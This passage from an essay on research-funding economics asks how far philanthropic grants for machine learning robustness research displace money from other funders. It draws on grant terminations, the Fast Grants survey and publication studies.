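The federal grant terminations of 2025 offer another way to study displacement. Researchers suddenly lost money for projects already under way, and economists could check whether foundations, companies or universities replaced it. In the University of Michigan Institute for Social Research's *The economic effects of federal cuts to US science*, Jason Owen-Smith estimates that federal grants support 646,000 researchers, of whom 48% are students and trainees. This figure doesn't measure how many of them would stop doing research without the grants.

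The terminations would be an imperfect guide to the effect of one philanthropic grant. Officials chose many of the grants to terminate by subject, so the laboratories that lost money may differ from those that kept it. Other funders also cannot replace a large cut as easily as a single grant. Universities spent $52.2 billion on research in science fields in 2014. If federal agencies provided 63% of it and nonprofits about 5.5%, nonprofits would have had to more than double their spending to make up for a 10% federal cut. So even if other funders replaced little of the money lost in the terminations, they might still replace most of what one professor lost from a single grant.

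### Asking the recipients

The simplest way to estimate additionality is to ask grantees what they would have done without the money. Fast Grants, a programme run by Patrick Collison, Tyler Cowen and Patrick Hsu, promised scientists working on COVID-19 a decision within days. When it surveyed recipients after the first year of the pandemic, 64% said that the work would not have happened without the grant, and 32% thought the grant had brought their work forward by a few months.

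Taken literally, the first answer would imply displacement of at most 36% if the projects were equal in size. This is probably too low, because scientists were likely to feel grateful to a programme that had helped them in an emergency, and some may have hoped for more money from the same people. Anonymity does not remove gratitude, and people easily forget the alternatives they were considering a year earlier.

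Recipients can also overstate additionality while answering honestly, because they were asked about a project. Suppose a professor spends a grant on a project that would otherwise have been dropped, but without the grant the same student would have worked on a different project on the same subject. The professor can truthfully say that the work would not have happened, but the grant changed which paper the laboratory wrote and may not have added any research on that subject. Recipients also can't easily tell whether a rival group would have had the same idea six months later.

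This helps explain how 64% of recipients could report that a grant was essential when Jacob and Lefgren found only a 7% rise in publications. The 64% refers to particular projects and the 7% to a researcher's whole output, so they could both be accurate. The pandemic also made the Fast Grants projects unusually urgent. A decision after the normal months of review might have come too late to be useful, while most robustness projects could have waited.

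A safety funder could get more reliable answers by asking applicants, before they know the decision, to list their other pending proposals and describe their plans if they get nothing. The funder could then follow both successful and rejected applicants to see whether the plans were accurate. Rejected applicants have little reason to flatter the funder, although some may exaggerate how well they managed without the grant. Twenty or 30 of these records would be too few to estimate the average effect reliably, but they would show how often somebody else paid for the same project.

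### From medicine to machine learning

The NIH grants in Jacob and Lefgren's study were about five times as large as Open Philanthropy's typical robustness grant. Machine learning projects are often cheap enough for a professor to start without a dedicated grant. This makes displacement more likely, since a small company gift or a few months of a student's time may be enough to replace the grant. But a grant that pays for a whole student can have more effect per dollar than one that pays for laboratory animals, chemicals and machines.

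Studies of other fields with cheap projects tend to find positive effects. *Human capital, gender, institutional environment and research funding* found that German psychologists who received grants published 44% more than expected. The study compares researchers with their own earlier record, so the result is not just due to productive people winning more grants. However, people often apply when they have a promising new idea, which might explain some of the increase.

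*Political Hegemony, Imitation Isomorphism, and Project Familiarity* (2024) uses 9,501 grants to American social scientists and also finds that funding increased output and citations. Funding did not significantly increase publication in the most prestigious journals, but it reduced publication in the least prestigious ones. To separate the effect of funding from that of talent, the study predicts who gets funded partly from scholars' power within academia. This works only if power does not help scholars publish in other ways. The paper includes tests that support this approach, but powerful professors have more students and collaborators even without a new grant, which could help them publish more.

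These estimates are much higher than the 7% for NIH grants. The reason may be that the research is cheaper, since a grant can transform a psychologist's budget but make little difference to a large medical laboratory. The weaker methods could explain the gap just as well. Computing costs have also made parts of robustness research more expensive. An experiment on a small image classifier may need one graphics card, but the ring attack on KataGo needed far more computing.

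Competition from companies is a bigger difference. A medical researcher who loses a grant usually looks for another one. A machine learning researcher who loses a grant, or a student who gets no stipend, may take a company job instead. Those who continue to work on robustness at a company may publish less of it. A study like Jacob and Lefgren's would count this unpublished work as lost research, even though it had moved out of public view. Grants could therefore have more effect on open research than on research as a whole.

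Companies also have a large influence on the research that is published. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* counts papers on generative AI from a sample of leading companies and universities between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies published 1,527 papers, which received 119,845 citations, or about 78 each. The universities published 3,578 papers, which received 78,858 citations, or about 22 each. The number of extra university papers is therefore not a good measure of what a grant contributes to the field, since a grant could add several papers that nobody uses, or one attack that three companies have to defend against.

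Machine learning researchers also change subjects faster than medical researchers do. Myers's estimate of the cost of changing direction is probably too high for robustness researchers, several of whom moved from image classifiers to language models within a few years. This makes them easier for a funder to influence, but the influence is less likely to last, because a professor who moves into robustness for a three-year grant can leave just as easily when the grant ends. Results also become public within months and lose their value sooner, so a five-year count of publications would count a paper that was briefly useful in its first year the same as one that appeared after the field had moved on.

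None of these studies supports a numerical range for the displacement caused by robustness grants. Jacob and Lefgren's result is consistent with anything from no replacement to almost complete replacement, depending on how productive the money is. Lanahan and colleagues found leverage, but they did not measure the effect of private grants on federal money. The Fast Grants survey's low figure reflects the question it asked more than the effect of the money. A funder can still test whether a grant would be worthwhile by using the earlier formula with several values of *d*, such as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. If the decision changes between them, the most useful next step is to find out what other proposals the professor has pending.
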